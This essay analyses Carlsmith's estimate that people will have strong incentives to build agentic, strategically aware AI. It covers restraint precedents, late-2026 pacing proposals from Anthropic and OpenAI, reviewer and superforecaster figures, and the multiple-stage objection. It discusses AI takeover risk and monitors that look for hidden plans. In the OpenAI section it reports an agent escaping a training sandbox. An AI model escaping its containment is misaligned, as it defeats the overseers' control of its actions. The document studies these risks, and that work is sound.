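Carlsmith doesn't think competition has to end badly. Drug companies also race to be first, and their safety standards have not collapsed. He suggests that customers, regulators and the courts may have kept the minimum standard high enough. This comparison is encouraging if AI has similar institutions or soon will. Regulators can keep an unsafe drug off the market, but they would have to act earlier with AI, because a company could build a dangerous system and use it internally before selling it.

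Carlsmith's other precedents are technologies that people pursued less than he would have predicted from incentives alone. Well-known accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power in countries such as the United States, a decline he suspects did more harm than good. He says that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further than they have. People have also refrained from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons. He gives some of this only as his impression of the history.

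Some of these cases are more relevant to AI than others. A country that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas, and countries that banned human cloning did not lose wars or markets to those that allowed it. Nuclear weapons are the closest parallel, because rivals do gain by having them. Restraint limited how many countries built them but did not stop the leading powers from building thousands. Carlsmith raises all these precedents when discussing how people might respond to AI failures, not whether they would build APS systems at all. If the precedents apply to the incentives premise, they support the possibility that accidents, law or moral objections could eventually outweigh the attractions of building APS systems.

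### Slowing down in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies set up a new test of how far competitors will hold back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation to slow the development of the most capable models and described voluntary steps by his company, Anthropic. One was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

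The effect on dangerous capabilities may be much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a median delay of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Other research at the company continues while pretraining waits. The group expected a longer delay from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. If the company continued this as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

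Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months. His estimate generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. He considers the longer wait useful but far too little, and would prefer to pause AI research and development and negotiate an international slowdown.

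Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He accepts that competition can lower safety standards but thinks it can also raise them. For example, he writes that when new recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, other companies become interested in adopting it. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic induces others to race by racing to superintelligence in order to set an example.

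OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They write that competition drives progress and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems, but they also want limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI says it has already paused training and testing of its most capable models once, in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

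Both companies have therefore shown some willingness to give up speed while explaining why they intend to keep building, which fits the incentives premise quite well. OpenAI suggests basing limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such a limit could rule out a pure text predictor with no objectives, yet still let a company use reinforcement learning to make its model a better agent. The suggestion to base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do is more relevant to agency, since monitors look for hidden plans, among other things.

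Amodei proposes a waiting period to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement, a task that would require agency. But the rule would cover any use of a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, including using it to advise human researchers. His requirements for risk assessments and outside testing apply to frontier models whether or not they make plans.

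These proposals mostly restrain capability in general. A delay of weeks or months makes little difference to a premise about incentives up to 2070, particularly one conditional on APS systems being feasible. Stricter rules could matter more if they made agents expensive compared with other systems. A limit aimed at agency might restrict reinforcement learning on long tasks while letting companies make text predictors as good as they liked. Companies would also lose the agents that their customers are now buying, and neither company has proposed such a limit.

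## The estimates of Carlsmith, the reviewers and the superforecasters

Carlsmith's 80% for the incentives premise describes how he would bet. Open Philanthropy's questionnaire for the report's reviewers explains such probabilities through lotteries. Someone who gives the premise 80% would be as happy with a lottery that pays $10,000 if the premise is true as with one that pays $10,000 if a ten-sided die shows one of eight chosen numbers. The remaining 20% mostly reflects Carlsmith's doubt that difficult work requires planning. He asked readers to hold all his numbers "very lightly".

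### What the premise can do to the total

In the order of the six premises, Carlsmith's calculation is:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5.1%

The total is proportional to the incentives figure. The other five figures multiply to about 6.4%, which would be the total if the incentives premise were certain. At 50% the total would be 3.2%, and at 20% it would be 1.3%. Changing the incentives figure can therefore lower Carlsmith's estimate much more than it can raise it. He also tried optimistic and pessimistic values for all the premises and got totals from about 0.1% to about 40%, a range that has to come mostly from the other five.

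In a note of May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total estimate to more than 10% without revising any single premise. Even if he had raised the incentives premise to 100%, the product of the other five probabilities would also have to rise by more than half to reach that total, unless he was giving more weight to catastrophes that the six premises leave out. He still used 80% for incentives in October 2023, when he compared his figures with those of a panel of superforecasters.

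### The invited reviewers

*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects the reviews of the draft that Open Philanthropy solicited, with Carlsmith's replies. He published it in December 2021 and added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public. The reviewers included philosophers (Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace), people who work on AI risk (Garfinkel, Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares) and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called himself "less steeped in the AI debate". Two more were anonymous. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so their estimates aren't a survey of expert opinion.

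| Reviewer | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 65% |
| Lifland | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Aschenbrenner | 80% | 40% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 80% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Tarsney | 80% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 80% | 30% | 2% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 65% | 12% |
| Nanda | 50% | 70% | 9% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 50% | 80% | 2% |
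| Anonymous computer scientist | 50% | no figure | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 20% | 0.1% | 0.00002% |
| Soares | no figure | 95% | above 77% |

The median of the eleven figures for incentives is 80%, the same as Carlsmith's. The mean is about 67%, because the figures from Thorstad and the three reviewers at 50% lower it.

A reviewer's estimate for the incentives premise is a poor guide to how worried they were overall. All four reviewers who matched Carlsmith's 80% put the overall risk below his 5%. Nanda gave the premise 50% but put the overall risk at 9%. Multiplying each reviewer's six estimates together gives about 44% for Kokotajlo and 0.4% for Garfinkel, a ratio of more than 100. Incentives accounts for a factor of only 1.125 in that ratio, and Alignment Difficulty for a factor of five.

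Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, left the premise out of his estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number much too low. He put Possibility at 85%, something like Alignment Difficulty at 95% given Possibility alone, and catastrophe at 95% given both. Those figures multiply to about 77%.

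### Reasons for the high and low figures

Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel both gave 80%, but for different reasons. Aschenbrenner put most weight on usefulness. He thought it quite plausible that AI would need planning and strategic awareness to cause explosive economic growth. A system that only answers questions makes workers more productive, but firms still need people to act on the answers, so the supply of workers limits growth. A system that could replace workers would remove that limit, so the incentive to build it would be extremely large.

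He also expected APS systems to arrive later than other very capable AI, and put the probability that they would be feasible by 2070 at only 25%. This is consistent with his 80% estimate, which assumes that they are feasible by then. But a later arrival means that APS systems would have to compete with better alternatives than those of 2021, and his argument depends on those alternatives still needing human workers alongside them.

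Garfinkel, in his answers to Open Philanthropy, found Carlsmith's point about available techniques the most compelling. He was less sure that planning would appear as a side effect, since he thought some kinds of network could not plan however large they grew. He wrote that the most relevant evidence would be models that perform dramatically better when they get more "time to think". Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's now do this. There is therefore less reason for his doubt than there was in 2021, though doing better with more time does not amount to planning with a model of the world.

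The low figures are harder to explain, because Carlsmith summarised each reviewer's main objections to the whole report, and not all of them concern incentives. Nanda wanted more attention to the biases of people who decide whether to deploy a system, and Levinstein to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems. Neither objection is a reason to doubt that people will want APS systems.

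The anonymous software engineer suggested that demand for machine-learning products might slow down. This doubt is more basic than Carlsmith's own doubts, in which he takes demand for advanced AI for granted. As of late 2026, the market for AI agents gives little support to the engineer's worry.

The anonymous computer scientist was unsure what counts as an APS system, and Thorstad wanted to know what agentic planning is and how broad strategic awareness has to be. Someone who expects enormous demand for AI agents could still give the premise a low probability, depending on how these terms are defined. If strategic awareness only requires knowing that a job can't be finished after someone switches the system off, many useful products will qualify. If it requires a detailed model of political and military power, far fewer will, and customers may have no reason to pay for that extra awareness.

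These doubts may have produced the low figures, but that is an inference. Doubts about a definition don't have to lower an estimate. Lifland, for example, also asked for more clarity about strategic awareness, but he gave 90%.

Garfinkel proposed a simpler definition, under which an APS system is one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant, long-lasting power over its users. Carlsmith objected that this would include systems that generate plans without using them to pursue anything. If such systems count, demand for good advice might be enough to make the incentives premise true. But Garfinkel's definition would also exclude some systems that Carlsmith's includes. Carlsmith measures capability against today's world, so a system could qualify even if everyone's defences had improved so much that it had no route to power. Under Garfinkel's definition,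 that system would not qualify. The change could therefore raise or lower the 80% estimate, depending on which kind of case is more common.

Carlsmith's loose definition also helps explain why Garfinkel gave 80% to Incentives but 15% to Alignment Difficulty. Garfinkel pointed out that someone who mostly stays home and plays video games is still an agentic planner with strategic awareness. Carlsmith agreed, but replied that the hard part is making a system that is equally harmless and also outperforms people at science or military strategy. Someone who shares Garfinkel's view can expect plenty of demand for agentic, strategically aware systems without expecting them to be dangerous.

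Thorstad's doubts about danger lower his overall estimate much more than his doubts about incentives do. If he had been certain of the incentives premise, his estimate would have risen from about 0.00002% to about 0.0001%. In his 2026 paper, which is also about danger, he argues that no leading defence of the instrumental convergence thesis establishes it in a form strong enough for Carlsmith's conclusion. The thesis holds roughly that agents with many different goals would all have reason to seek power.

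### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, ran a separate exercise funded by Open Philanthropy. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them AI experts, answered nearly the same questions, each working alone. Their median estimate for the incentives premise was 85%, with individual estimates from 20% to 100%. The median was 89.5% among the AI experts and 82% among the others.

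Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers. Others joined them, and the final round of updates was in May 2023. The median of everyone's latest forecasts on incentives was 90%. The rise from 85% doesn't necessarily mean that discussion persuaded anyone, because the group had changed.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters as a team, 2023 |
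|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Power-Seeking | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises, including that people would have strong incentives to build APS systems and would find them hard to align. Their medians for those three premises multiply to about 42%, twice his 21%. But they expected much less harm to follow, and their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%.

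The same pattern is starker in individual answers. One AI expert gave 100% to both Incentives and Alignment Difficulty but 0.001% to Power-Seeking, and ended with an overall risk of 0.000002%. Another gave only 30% to Incentives and ended at 0.2%, close to the median. A superforecaster's estimate for Incentives is almost no help in guessing their overall estimate.

The superforecasters' 90% is some reassurance that Carlsmith's premise doesn't appeal only to people who worry about AI. He admits that the people he talks to about these issues, including friends and colleagues, are "heavily" selected for being concerned. But a good record on questions that resolve within a year or two is weaker evidence of accuracy about 2070, and nobody can score this forecast until people agree on what "strong" means.

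The forecasters may also have had a fairly modest kind of machine in mind. As a team, they gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by then. Carlsmith noted that these estimates are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he wondered whether they differ enough to justify such a gap. One AI expert found the concept of strategic awareness so unclear that they gave separate forecasts for two definitions of it. Their two estimates for the incentives premise average 89%, so neither can be lower than 78%. The choice of definition therefore made only a limited difference to that expert's estimate of whether people would want to build the systems.

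### The multiple-stage objection

Yudkowsky and others object to estimating risk this way. They argue that dividing a conclusion into many premises and multiplying the probabilities tends to produce an estimate that is too low. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

Part of the problem is that people dislike giving very high probabilities. Six premises at 90% each multiply to 53%, and six at 80% multiply to 26%, so a cautious forecaster can reach a low total while thinking every premise likely. If Carlsmith had divided the argument into ten premises at 90% each, the total would be 35%.

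People may also estimate a premise's probability without fully assuming that the earlier premises are true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that planning is extremely powerful. If it is, two premises each have a 90% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 30% chance. Each premise then has a 60% chance overall, and a careless forecaster multiplies these to get 36%. But the chance that both are true is half of 81% plus half of 9%, which is 45%. Assuming the first premise is true should have raised the probability of the second to 75%.

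Carlsmith's premises are probably linked. In his replies to Aschenbrenner, he said that if planning and strategic awareness gave no competitive advantage in fields like science and strategy, this would count against both the incentives premise and the later premises about whether people could correct the damage. So a forecaster who assumes strong incentives should already give those later premises a somewhat higher probability.

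Finally, the catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false. Carlsmith accepts this and calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds. He adds that he would feel "a *lot* less worried", at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more were false. Some events do require many conditions, and he also replies that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

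Respondents' estimates of the overall risk did not always match the product of their estimates for the separate premises. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' team medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the overall risk was 1%. The superforecasters' gap is weaker evidence of bias, because the medians for separate questions need not multiply to the median of the overall estimates.

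The objection has limited force when applied to the incentives premise alone. If Carlsmith's 80% is too low, raising it even to 100% would multiply his total by only 1.25. Omitting the premise is a different correction, because the total then includes catastrophes that happen when incentives are weak. When Carlsmith omits it, his estimate for Alignment Difficulty falls from 40% to 35%.

Those two figures imply a third. The 35% has to average over worlds with strong incentives, where Carlsmith gives 40%, and worlds without them:

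0.35 = 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × *x*

This gives *x* = 0.15, so Carlsmith's figures imply only a 15% chance that Alignment Difficulty is true where incentives are weak. If the probabilities of the last three premises stay the same, the total without the incentives premise is about 5.6%, half a percentage point of which comes from worlds with weak incentives.

The 15% is very sensitive to rounding. If Carlsmith's 35% was rounded from 34%, it would be 10%, and if from 36%, 20%. He probably chose 35% as a round number slightly below 40%, so the calculation is a better guide to the direction of his thinking than to a belief he would defend. The half-point also assumes that dangerous systems would do as much damage in a world where hardly anybody wanted them, which seems too pessimistic.

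### How strong is strong?

In 2025, in the comments on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, a post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Yudkowsky mocked Carlsmith's 5% estimate for involving "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Another commenter replied that this misstated the premise, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

The commenter who corrected him still agreed that the report suffered from the multiple-stage fallacy, arguing that AI could easily take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems, and gave the premise about 90%. A third participant thought that figure was too low and offered to bet against it. The proposed test was whether people would spend more than $1 billion a year on building such systems, and the participant had trouble imagining any definition of "strong" incentives that the world did not already meet.

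The reply was that "strong" should mean something much larger than $1 billion, and that the premise concerns incentives when APS systems become feasible. The commenter thought it very likely that people would pay more than $50 billion for a strong APS system if they could have one immediately. The remaining doubt was that, by the time anyone can build an APS system, another kind of AI might do the job better while narrowly missing the definition, perhaps because it doesn't plan with an accurate model of power. On further thought, the commenter said the figure might be closer to 95%.

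The two agreed about present demand but disagreed about what it shows. Spending on AI agents today shows that customers want systems that plan, but not what they will prefer when better alternatives exist. The commenter also wanted to exclude a future in which other systems automate the whole economy and strong incentives to build APS systems appear only much later. Carlsmith's wording doesn't clearly exclude that future, provided the incentives appear by 2070. A reader who thinks that future satisfies the premise has a reason to estimate above 90%, while one who requires APS systems to be competitive as soon as they are feasible has a reason to estimate lower.

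Other participants argued about whether Carlsmith should have known better in 2021. One thought his error was obvious in hindsight and revealed a bad method of thinking. Another answered that people who predicted correctly in advance deserve credit, but that calling the answer obvious afterwards adds no evidence. If the premise comes true, Carlsmith will have been less confident than Kokotajlo or Lifland, but his 80% estimate will still have favored the correct outcome.
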